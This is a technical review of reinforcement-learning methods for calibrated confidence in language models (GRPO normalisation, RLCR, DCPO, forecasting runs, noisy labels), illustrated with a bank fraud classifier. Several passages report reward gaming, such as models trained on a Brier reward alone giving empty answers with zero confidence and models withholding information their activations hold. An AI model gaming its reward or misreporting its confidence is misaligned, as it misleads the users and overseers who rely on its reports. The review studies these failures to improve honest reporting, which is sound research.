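*AlphaBet* proves that, with several labels, the distortion sharpens the target, and so produces overconfidence, if the more probable labels have the smaller spreads. Otherwise the distortion can flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one label to another.

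Suppose a message has probability 0.5 of being fraud, 0.3 of being advertising and 0.2 of being a genuine request. Half the rollouts report (0.60, 0.19, 0.21) and half report (0.40, 0.41, 0.19), so the average report matches the true probabilities. The reported probability of a genuine request hardly varies between rollouts. The log score for that label therefore has by far the smallest spread, and the label gets the largest boost. The target becomes about (0.34, 0.11, 0.55), which gives the highest probability to a genuine request, even though it is the least likely label.

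*AlphaBet* states that the proof covers only large groups, a fixed policy, and rollouts that work from the same evidence. Real rollouts may search for different things or reason differently, and the target shifts as the policy changes. The formula therefore describes the update at a given moment and doesn't by itself predict where training will end.

### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested the end point directly. They simulated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories and drew each category's true rate of "yes" at random between 0 and 1. Their simple model output one token, a percentage from 1 to 99, and had a separate adjustable parameter for each pairing of category and percentage. The reward was the log score of the observed answer.

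They then trained Qwen3-4B to estimate how likely it is that reducing a given gene's activity strongly affects a given pattern of gene expression. The correct answers came from a large published experiment that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. Half the cases were positive, and the genes altered in the test cases were not altered in the training set. The model produced four rollouts per question, each with its reasoning followed by a percentage.

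| Algorithm | ECE: synthetic | ECE: CRISPR | AUROC: synthetic | AUROC: CRISPR | Accuracy: synthetic | Accuracy: CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |

In the synthetic test, GRPO moved the predicted probability to 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and to 1% for every category below it. The calibration error is what this would produce. If the true rates are spread evenly, they are on average 0.25 from the nearer of 0 and 1, so predictions of 1% and 99% are off by about 0.24. Accuracy did not suffer, because moving a probability to the nearer extreme does not change which answer is more likely. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed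 the problem in both experiments.

The CRISPR result partly reflects when training stopped. Validation reward began to fall early in the GRPO run, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated that model at the same late step as the others to see where it would settle. The checkpoint with the best validation score would have been less overconfident, though also less trained.

Clipping is another possible source of bias. PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts and *clip* the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction. In the synthetic test, which used ten steps per batch and a limit of either 20% or 0.1%, clipping neither caused nor cured the overconfidence. GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239, while ECE for the other three algorithms stayed at or below 0.008.

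*AlphaBet* repeated the comparison on a harder task. It trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search dated news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket, with 16 rollouts per question and date. It used two pairs of runs, one with the Brier score as the reward and the other with the log score. Within each pair, the runs differed only in the division. The table gives results for 3,188 test forecasts, measured by the Brier score over the full list of outcomes, on a scale from −2 to 0.

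| Reward | Division | Mean Brier score | Mean log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | −0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | −0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | −0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | −0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The runs without the division scored better under both rules, including the one they weren't trained on. But the first run produced far more invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score. Excluding them reduces the gap in Brier score between the first two runs from 0.09 to about 0.04. The pair trained on the log score gives clearer evidence, because the numbers of invalid forecasts are almost equal and the gap is just as large. The untrained model scored −0.731 in the paper's main comparison, so training on the log score with the division seems to have been worse than no training.

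On forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, the scores still differed significantly, but the accuracies didn't. Most of the loss came from calibration. The classifier had become overconfident, although the theory allows other distortions when there are many outcomes.

All these experiments score every rollout in a group against the same outcome. The same is true for the bank if each rollout reports the probability of fraud. If each rollout reports confidence in its own label, one group can contain both right and wrong answers. A single standard deviation is then calculated from the rewards for both, and the derivation no longer applies directly. It still applies to any message when all the rollouts choose the same label.

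The bank can fix this by leaving out the division, or by dividing every group by the same constant if it wants to control the step size.

### When subtracting the mean also fails

Gao and colleagues show that, even without the division, the group mean in GRPO changes the objective when a rollout's reward depends on the other rollouts in its group. A rollout can then increase its own advantage by lowering the others' rewards, so GRPO trains the model to produce rollouts that score higher than the rest of their group.

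This could affect a classifier that expresses uncertainty by how often it samples each label. Suppose the bank wants 70% of rollouts for the parcel message to answer "fraud" and 30% "genuine". One reward for this purpose is twice the target share of the chosen label, minus the fraction of the other rollouts in the group that chose it. The group's expected reward is highest when the probability of "fraud" is 70%. By Gao and colleagues' formula, GRPO without normalisation instead settles at 100% with groups of two, about 97% with groups of eight, and 90% as the group size approaches infinity.

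Their experiments agree with the formula. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to match the spread of human answers on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions from many countries. With two samples per question, the model trained with GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Crediting each response with its effect on the whole group's reward reduced the error to 0.08. A classifier that states a probability avoids this problem under an ordinary Brier or log score, because each rollout's score depends only on that rollout's stated probability and the outcome.

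### One update for accuracy and calibration

When a reward scores both the label and the stated confidence, it is a separate question whether one update can improve both. Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds a Brier-score term for the stated confidence to the usual reward of 1 for a right answer. It then computes a single advantage from the sum and applies it to every token, including the reasoning.

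*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that accuracy and calibration conflict as training aims when a model is overconfident. It assumes that the model is on average more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so making right answers more likely also raises average confidence. Calibration requires lowering average confidence, because it is already too high. The paper concludes that the gradients for the two aims point in opposing directions, and gives this as the reason joint training loses accuracy.

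The proof defines calibration as the match between average confidence and accuracy, but it leaves a term out of the calibration gradient by treating accuracy as fixed. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and states 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong, so its average confidence is 0.92. If its accuracy rises by one percentage point, its average confidence rises by only 0.1 points, and the gap between them shrinks by 0.9 points. Improving accuracy can never worsen an overconfident model's calibration, as measured by the squared gap, because average confidence can't rise faster than accuracy.

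The Brier term in RLCR doesn't create the supposed conflict either. A model that states 0.9 for everything gets −0.01 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. The term gives wrong answers the higher score only when confidence is below 0.5. At a confidence of 0.2, for example, a right answer gets −0.64 and a wrong one gets −0.04. With the correctness reward included, the right answer still scores higher, but its advantage is 0.4 instead of the 1 it would have without the Brier term.

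The paper's experiments are better evidence than its proof. Its method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), computes two advantages for each rollout, one for correctness that applies only to the reasoning and answer, and one for confidence that applies only to the confidence written afterwards. The next table compares DCPO with GRPO rewarded for correctness alone and with the paper's own runs of RLCR. The figures are accuracy followed by ECE, as unweighted averages over five mathematics benchmarks or three programming benchmarks.

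| Model and task | Correctness only | Joint reward (RLCR) | Separate updates (DCPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4%, 0.248 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3%, 0.217 | 59.8%, 0.140 | 64.5%, 0.135 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4%, 0.287 | 48.2%, 0.186 | 51.5%, 0.175 |

RLCR and DCPO were almost equally well calibrated, so the main benefit of separation was accuracy. Part of RLCR's apparent accuracy loss arises because the correctness-only model it is compared with did not have to write a confidence. When the evaluation required the 8B correctness-only model to write one, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, within a percentage point of RLCR's. But DCPO also wrote confidences and reached 60.8%.

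An ablation isolates the effect of separate updates better because it keeps the rest of the method. Without separate updates, DCPO's accuracy on mathematics fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 0.258. The rise in ECE probably comes from noise that the correctness reward adds. The model writes its confidence after the answer, so the confidence tokens can't change whether the answer is right, and the correctness reward has no average effect on them. It still adds random variation, which can obscure the small differences between one stated confidence and another.

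### What the separate confidence reward elicits

DCPO's optimality theorem assumes a strictly proper score, but DCPO's actual reward is minus the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a target. The target for each answer is halfway between its correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in the group. Suppose 70% of the answers in a large group are right, and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average absolute difference is smallest at the median target, so a confidence of 0.85 earns the highest expected reward, although the honest confidence is 0.7.

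The paper includes the group's accuracy to reduce noise. On Qwen3-8B, using only each answer's own correctness gave 58.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.138, while using only the group's accuracy gave 60.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.209. Mixing the two gave the lowest ECE.

This part of the method would help the bank less than it helps in mathematics, where different rollouts often reach different answers and their average accuracy indicates how hard the problem is for the model. If all eight rollouts label the parcel message "fraud", the group's accuracy is either 0 or 1, and averaging removes none of the uncertainty about whether the message is fraud. The bank could keep the separate updates and use an ordinary Brier score for the confidence.

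### Whether joint training must cost accuracy

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improved calibration without reducing accuracy in their own experiments, so a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Theory supports this result, but only at the optimum. If the stated confidence is honest, an answer that is right with probability p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This increases with p, so the answer most likely to be right still earns the most.

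But p² rises slowly when p is low. Improving p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while improving it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A plain correctness reward would add 0.10 in both cases. A model trained jointly on correctness and confidence may therefore learn less from questions it mostly gets wrong. The results for Qwen3-8B in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* are consistent with this. Compared with the model that also had to write a confidence but was rewarded only for correctness, RLCR was 1.6 to 3 points more accurate on the three easier mathematics benchmarks, but 7.2 and 4.2 points less accurate on the two hardest, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

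The explanation is only a conjecture. Each AIME edition has 30 problems, so the larger loss is about two problems. The 14-billion-parameter model also lost accuracy on all five benchmarks under RLCR, including the easiest. Where training divides by the group's standard deviation, that division cancels part of the unevenness.

Separating the updates also has a disadvantage for a bank that mainly wants a good probability. With a joint reward, the Brier term trains the reasoning too, so the classifier gets a higher reward for looking up the company name or checking the web address if that helps it tell frauds from genuine messages. Under DCPO, only the correctness of the label trains the reasoning. A check that moves the probability of fraud from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't change the label, so DCPO doesn't train the classifier to make it.

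## How calibrated the trained models are

Even when the update follows the expected reward, the fifth premise still requires that training get close to the optimum and that the result hold on new inputs. No theorem guarantees this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that one widely used reward gives a model the right incentive for calibration but doesn't guarantee it, and tells developers to check on held-out data. In the checks so far, models have been well calibrated on questions like those in training and much less so on others.

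### RLCR on familiar questions

RLCR's reward is the sum of a correctness reward and a Brier score. Damani and colleagues used it to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from a modified HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs. They had removed none of the two paragraphs that contain the answer for a third of the questions, one for another third, and both for the rest, so the model had to guess on many questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They used GRPO with 32 rollouts per question but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the overconfidence that this division causes can't have affected the results. They trained another copy of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math.

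The table compares RLCR with a model rewarded only for correct answers (RLVR) and with several ways of getting a confidence estimate from the RLVR model after training. The classifiers are separate 7-billion-parameter models that read a question and the RLVR model's solution and predict whether the answer is right. The probe is a linear function of the RLVR model's last-layer activations. The HotpotQA test had 1,000 questions with both paragraphs present, and the mathematics figures are averages over three benchmarks.

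| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | AUROC | Brier | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.53 | 0.39 | 0.56 | −0.40 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.50 | −0.37 | 0.26 | 0.47 | −0.28 |
| RLVR, classifier trained on log score | 0.07 | 0.66 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.78 | −0.15 |
| RLVR, classifier trained on Brier score | 0.09 | 0.65 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.78 | −0.15 |
| RLVR, probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.24 | 0.13 | 0.65 | −0.19 |
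| RLVR, probability of answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | −0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | −0.21 | 0.10 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its accuracy was 62.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 63.0% for RLVR, and 72.7% on mathematics, compared with 72.9% for RLVR.

An ECE of 0.03 is about as low as this test could measure. With 1,000 questions spread over ten bins, the observed frequency in each bin varies enough by chance that even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03. On 500 held-out questions of the modified kind used in training, RLCR's ECE was 0.08, roughly twice what a perfectly calibrated model would have with that many questions.

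Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from lowering confidence on all answers. At RLCR's accuracy, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.62 would score about −0.235, which would account for more than four-fifths of the rise from −0.37 to −0.21. The rest came from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which the model did only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69. On the modified questions AUROC was 0.80, probably because a missing paragraph is an easy sign that the answer may be wrong.

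The low ECE on HotpotQA also depends on the model. RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B, which remained badly miscalibrated. AUROC was 0.58 in both cases.

### Information that the report leaves out

On mathematics, the separate classifiers had a better Brier score than RLCR and a much better AUROC. A classifier starts from the same Qwen model and is given only a question and a worked solution, both of which the RLCR model also has in its context when it writes its confidence. If the classifier gets a better probability from them, the RLCR model's report falls short of honesty in the sense of using all the available information.

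The difference in Brier score is about 0.02. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, this would correspond to a typical error of about 0.14 in RLCR's reports. The classifier's probabilities aren't exactly right, so the true error could be larger. The comparison is also approximate because the two models wrote different solutions, although they were almost equally accurate.

Damani and colleagues noticed that the model's analyses of its mathematics were generic, so they fine-tuned it on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, before RLCR training. The model then slightly outperformed both classifiers, with an AUROC of 0.78 and a Brier score of −0.14. The RLCR reward was the same with and without this fine-tuning, so the reward alone had not been enough for the model to find the better analyses.

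The extra step lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%, often because the model found the right answer and then put an arbitrary number in the answer field. Adding a short instruction to the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar dependence on the starting point. Training with RLCR and two related methods improved the Brier score and ECE but lowered AUROC. The models sampled few distinct confidence values for each question, which limits what reinforcement learning can discover. A preparatory stage called CalibSFT doubled the number of distinct values, and all three measures then improved. Damani and colleagues saw AUROC rise on HotpotQA, but their base model's AUROC started close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

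The written analysis improves calibration, but most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis at test time reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, but cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. A bank that processes many messages might accept the higher calibration error in exchange for shorter responses.

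### RLCR on unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues also tested the HotpotQA-trained models on six datasets not used in training. RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for RLVR, 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.24 for the better of the two classifiers. The last column below gives the Brier score of a hypothetical forecaster that always gives RLCR's accuracy on the dataset as its confidence.

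| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE | RLCR AUROC | RLCR Brier | Constant forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
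| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 | −0.21 | −0.17 |

These results are far from the optimum. Because ECE can't exceed the square root of the shortfall in Brier score, an ECE of 0.34 implies a shortfall of at least 0.12. The minimum shortfall averages about 0.05 over the six datasets. For any given answer, an honest confidence earns the most on average under RLCR's reward, but this describes only the best policy for the training questions, so it doesn't rule out large errors on other questions.

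The errors are also in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA the model is right 91% of the time, so overconfidence can add at most 0.09 to its ECE, and most of the 0.30 must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA it is right 12% of the time, so most of the 0.34 must be overconfidence. If each error were entirely in one direction, average confidence would be 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and 0.46 on SimpleQA. Accuracy differs by 79 percentage points, but confidence would differ by only about 15. The model seems to have kept roughly the confidence that suited its training questions and adjusted it too little.

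Pooling these two datasets would hide the miscalibration. In an equal mixture, average confidence would be about 0.54 and accuracy 0.52, even though the model's confidence was off by about 0.3 on each dataset. Damani and colleagues avoid this by computing ECE for each dataset before averaging.

On CommonsenseQA, RLCR was worse calibrated than RLVR. Damani and colleagues call RLVR's good calibration spurious, because its confidence is between 85% and 100% on every question and the dataset happens to be easy. Their explanation is convincing, but RLVR also had the better Brier score (−0.09 against −0.17), so someone who used the model only for questions that easy would have been better off with RLVR's uniformly high confidence.

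The constant forecaster beats RLCR on average, and RLCR clearly beats it only on TriviaQA. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows a model's accuracy on a new task without labelled examples. But it suggests correcting the general level of RLCR's confidences, which a bank could do with a few hundred labelled messages. The confidences still carry information about which answers are right, and the correction wouldn't change their order. Even without correction, weighting each vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote when Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question.

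### Confidence in contradictory answers

The confidences can be tested without knowing the correct labels. Suppose the bank samples many responses to the parcel message. Some answer "fraud" with an average confidence of 0.8, and the others answer "genuine" with an average of 0.6. Only one label can be right, so the two averages should total at most 1. The total of 1.4 suggests that some of these confidences are too high, but it doesn't prove it, because different lines of reasoning can reveal different evidence.

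Damani and colleagues ran this test by averaging the confidence for each distinct answer and adding up the averages. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered tightly around 1. On unfamiliar datasets, the totals exceeded 1, though by less than RLVR's did, so the model can still be highly confident in several answers that contradict one another.

They interpret the clustering of total confidence around 1 as a sign of well-calibrated beliefs. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because honest confidences add up to 1 only if the right answer is always among those sampled. If a model is right 62% of the time and its confidences are honest, some of the totals should be well below 1.

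Another test fixed the answer and sampled several analyses of it. The confidences varied little for most questions, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly. This consistency doesn't establish calibration, because a model that always reported 0.6 would also show it.

### Training only the confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues use PPO to train only the model's confidence, not its answers, so the training can't reward a deliberately wrong answer. The reward is their clipped log score. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA and compared it with a probe, here a small network that predicts from the model's hidden activations whether its answer is right. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

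| Test set | Untrained | Probe | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346, 0.59 | 0.019, 0.82 | 0.023, 0.86 |
| CommonsenseQA (new) | 0.282, 0.54 | 0.482, 0.54 | 0.293, 0.64 |
| MedQA (new) | 0.448, 0.51 | 0.210, 0.55 | 0.115, 0.66 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training. On two new tasks, MedQA and CommonsenseQA, discrimination improved, but ECE improved only on MedQA. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite the CommonsenseQA result as a reason not to rely on ECE alone. That is fair, but an ECE of 0.29 on CommonsenseQA is still poor.

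ECE also fell for four other models, though none got as low as 0.023. Their ECE started between 0.28 and 0.53 and ended at 0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.092 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.130 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.148 for Qwen2.5 3B. The probe had a lower ECE on all four. On QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers, training reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.08 in one comparison and to 0.11 in another. A model trained on single answers had an ECE of 0.18 on QAMPARI.

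The probe is relevant to honesty in the everyday sense, that a model's report should match what it internally represents. If a probe predicted correctness much better than the stated confidence did, the model would hold information that it wasn't reporting. On TriviaQA, the trained confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probe did, so the comparison shows no sign of unreported information. But a small probe may miss information the model has. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also don't isolate what training added to the model's internal states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a more direct design. It freezes a model after calibration training and tests whether the model's activations still predict correctness on unfamiliar problems where its stated confidence fails.

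Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with less success. They trained their finished RLVR model further, applying a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, ECE was low at 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53 and the Brier score was −0.24, almost exactly what a constant confidence would give. They suspect that RLVR had left the model's outputs with too little variety for further training to be effective. The Llama model had not been trained with RLVR.

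### Low calibration error without honesty

A model can have an almost perfect ECE because it has stopped answering. When Damani and colleagues applied a Brier reward alone to the whole response, their model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy and ECE were both zero. Tan and colleagues report a similar case on mathematics. Qwen3-4B, trained with a Brier reward, had an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.98, which on their own would suggest that the training had succeeded, but its accuracy was about 0.1%.

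A correctness bonus keeps a model from giving a wrong answer with zero confidence only if the bonus is large enough relative to the scoring rule it is paired with. Damani and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution and predicts the next one. The prompt also allows it to answer −1 with zero confidence. When trained with the Brier score, the model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.02. When trained with the log score, it answered −1 almost every time.

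With a bonus of 1 and the log score, an honest answer that is right with probability p earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. This is negative when p is below about 0.65, while an answer sure to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, which explains the collapse on the toy prompt. The same reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and ECE 0.07, even though the model was surely less than 65% sure of many answers. Unlike the toy prompt, the HotpotQA prompt didn't explicitly offer the option of a sure mistake, so training may never have found it.

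ECE can also miss errors in a useful classifier. Suppose the fraud classifier reports 0.7 for two equally common kinds of message, parcel fees and password resets. If 90% of the parcel messages and 50% of the resets are frauds, the overall fraud rate is 70% and ECE is zero. But each report differs by 0.2 from the fraud rate for its kind of message, and a bank that blocks only above 0.8 lets all the parcel frauds through. An honest report in the information sense would be calibrated within every group that the classifier can tell apart. The bank can check calibration within the groups it thinks of, but there will always be groups it hasn't checked.

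### Forecasting future events

Forecasting is classification with a label that doesn't exist yet. The model can't have memorised the outcome, and even a well-informed reader would be unsure of it, so forecasting is closer to the parcel message than a mathematics problem is.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained language models on questions from Polymarket, where a share's price serves as the crowd's probability. *FutureWorld* (2026), a later paper on a system for training forecasters, describes their main run as a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a Brier reward on more than 110,000 resolved events, with the relevant information already in the prompt. No single model matched the market's Brier score.

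The models' forecasts might still contain information that the price doesn't reflect. To test this, Turtel and colleagues simulated buying or selling one share per question according to the model's probability. Betting only when the model's expected profit exceeded its ECE kept almost all the gains and avoided the losing bets. For example, with an ECE of 0.05 and a price of 0.60, a forecast of 0.70 would lead to a bet but one of 0.63 would not, ignoring fees.

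A profit shows that the model adds information to the price, but it is weak evidence that the model's reported probabilities are honest. At a price of 0.60, a model that reports 0.99 makes the same one-share bet as one that honestly reports 0.70. Where the market was highly confident, the best model's bets against it did no better than chance. Reports above 0.95 matter most to a bank that blocks only when the reported probability exceeds that threshold.

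Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used GRPO to train models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with access to old versions of Wikipedia pages or to news summaries. The smallest, a Qwen 2.5 model, outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model from 2024, on cross-entropy from the market's probabilities. This is the log score averaged over those probabilities instead of computed from the actual outcome. It is less noisy than scoring against a single outcome, but a model scores best by matching the market, so the measure penalizes a forecaster that is right where the market is wrong.

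### AlphaBet's forecasts

In its main run, *AlphaBet* trained the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, using the Brier score without GRPO's division. Each event supplied about four forecasts from different dates. The main test covered 230 events from March to May 2026, and a second used the FutureX forecasting benchmark. *AlphaBet*'s Brier scores cover the full list of outcomes, so they aren't comparable with RLCR's.

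| Forecaster | Main test: accuracy | Brier | FutureX: accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 22.9% | −0.771 | 30.6% | −0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | −0.731 | 51.3% | −0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | −0.668 | 53.2% | −0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | −0.626 | 57.9% | −0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | −0.624 | 58.9% | −0.497 |

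On the main test, the untrained model scored only slightly better than a forecast of equal probabilities, and training more than tripled that margin. Using several dates helped most when the event was far off, improving the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

AlphaBet's average log score was still well below the market's after training, though the gap had narrowed from 0.73 to 0.40. A gap of 0.40 means that the market's probability for the eventual outcome was typically about one and a half times AlphaBet's. Some of the gap must come from traders having more information, since they could use sources that weren't in AlphaBet's news archive.

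These forecasting runs are also the main evidence on how well training with proper scores works in large models. According to *FutureWorld*, Jeen and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward on about 10,000 yes/no questions, and it improved notably on a benchmark from the forecasting site Metaculus. The largest known test of RLCR itself, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used a 14-billion-parameter model.

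The closest substitute is a baseline in *AlphaBet*, which trained the same GLM model with an existing method called OpenForecaster. For a valid answer, OpenForecaster's reward works out as 2 for being correct plus the Brier score of the stated confidence, which is RLCR's reward with the bonus for correctness doubled. The resulting model scored −0.765 on the main test, slightly worse than the untrained model, and −0.583 on FutureX, slightly better. These scores are weak evidence of its calibration because it stated one answer with one confidence, and for the main test the evaluators had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. It also searched less than the untrained model, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4.

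### Separating the information gap from the reporting gap

These gains could come from finding better evidence, which narrows the information gap, or from using evidence better, which narrows the reporting gap. To separate the two, *AlphaBet* saved the articles found by the untrained model and those found by the trained model. It then gave both sets to several models that could read but not search, and asked each for a forecast. The table gives their Brier scores.

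| Reader | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | −0.702 | −0.686 | −0.801 |
| AlphaBet | −0.642 | −0.628 | −0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.649 | −0.638 | −0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.623 | −0.612 | −0.725 |

Every reader scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles that AlphaBet had found. Two of the readers came from other companies, so the articles were more useful in general, not just to AlphaBet. With the articles held fixed, replacing the untrained reader with AlphaBet improved the score by about 0.06, so better reporting contributed about four times as much as better searching in this test.

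More than half of the reporting gain (0.035) appeared even without any articles. Without them, the untrained model scored −0.801, worse than the −0.771 it would have scored by giving every outcome the same probability. AlphaBet scored −0.765, about level with equal probabilities. Some of what it learned may therefore have been to avoid overconfident probabilities, which a proper score is supposed to discourage.

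The rest of the gain is harder to interpret. The reporting gap closes if a reader draws better conclusions from an article or if it states its existing conclusions more honestly, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

The swap also measures only how much the gaps shrank, not how large they still are, because that depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.016 better than AlphaBet on AlphaBet's own articles, which is weak evidence that the articles contained information AlphaBet's forecasts didn't reflect. But the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and Terra is a newer model that may have more background knowledge about these events.

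## When the label is not the truth

A proper score elicits the probability of whatever outcome the trainer records. The sixth premise is that this outcome is the fact the user asks about, and that the model's reported probability doesn't affect it. Either part can fail even when the other five premises hold.

### Labels from a fallible checker

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to report the probability that a Python function is correct, and labels each function by whether it passes a set of tests. Half of the functions are correct, and all of these pass. The tests miss 30% of the buggy ones, so 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 of all the functions pass. If the classifier can't tell the functions apart, 0.65 is its best report under any strictly proper score, although each function has only a 0.5 chance of being correct. The Brier score averages −0.2275 for reporting 0.65 and −0.25 for reporting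 0.5, so training would move a classifier that correctly reports 0.5 toward 0.65.

Evaluating with the same tests can't reveal the problem, because a report of 0.65 gets an ECE of zero and a report of 0.5 gets an ECE of 0.15. More training data doesn't help either.

In general, let α be the share of false cases that the checker records as true, and β the share of true cases that it records as false. If the true probability is p, the best report is

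q = α + (1 − α − β)p.

All honest reports therefore lie between α and 1 − β. In the example α is 0.3 and β is 0, so the classifier reports 0.3 even for a function it can identify with certainty as buggy.

Suppose the bank's fraud label records complaints, and that 60% of fraud victims complain but only 2% of people who receive a genuine message do. The best report for the parcel message, which has a 0.7 probability of fraud, is then about 0.43. Even a message that is certain to be fraud gets only 0.6, so a bank that blocks only above 0.95 would block no messages.

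Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (q − α)/(1 − α − β).

The correction turns 0.65 back into 0.5. The bank could also leave the reports uncorrected and lower its blocking threshold to 0.57, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.95.

To make the correction, someone has to estimate α and β by finding the truth for a sample of cases. About 84 buggy functions would give an estimate of α with a standard error of 0.05. If α and β add up to 1, the label is unrelated to the truth and no correction is possible. When their sum is close to 1, the division magnifies every error in the report. With both rates at 0.4, for example, it multiplies an error by five.

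The error rates must also be the same for every kind of input that the classifier can distinguish. Suppose the tests miss 10% of the bugs in short functions and 50% in long ones, and half of the functions of each kind are correct. The classifier learns to report 0.55 for short functions and 0.75 for long ones. Correcting both with the average rate of 0.3 gives 0.36 and 0.64, but the right answer is 0.5 for both.

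A developer who knows the checker's error rates can build the correction into the reward instead. When β is zero, the classifier earns the usual S(q, 1) if a function passes and [S(q, 0) − αS(q, 1)]/(1 − α) if it fails. Averaged over the checker's mistakes, this reward equals the score against the true label, so the classifier learns to report 0.5 directly.

### When an unchecked answer pays

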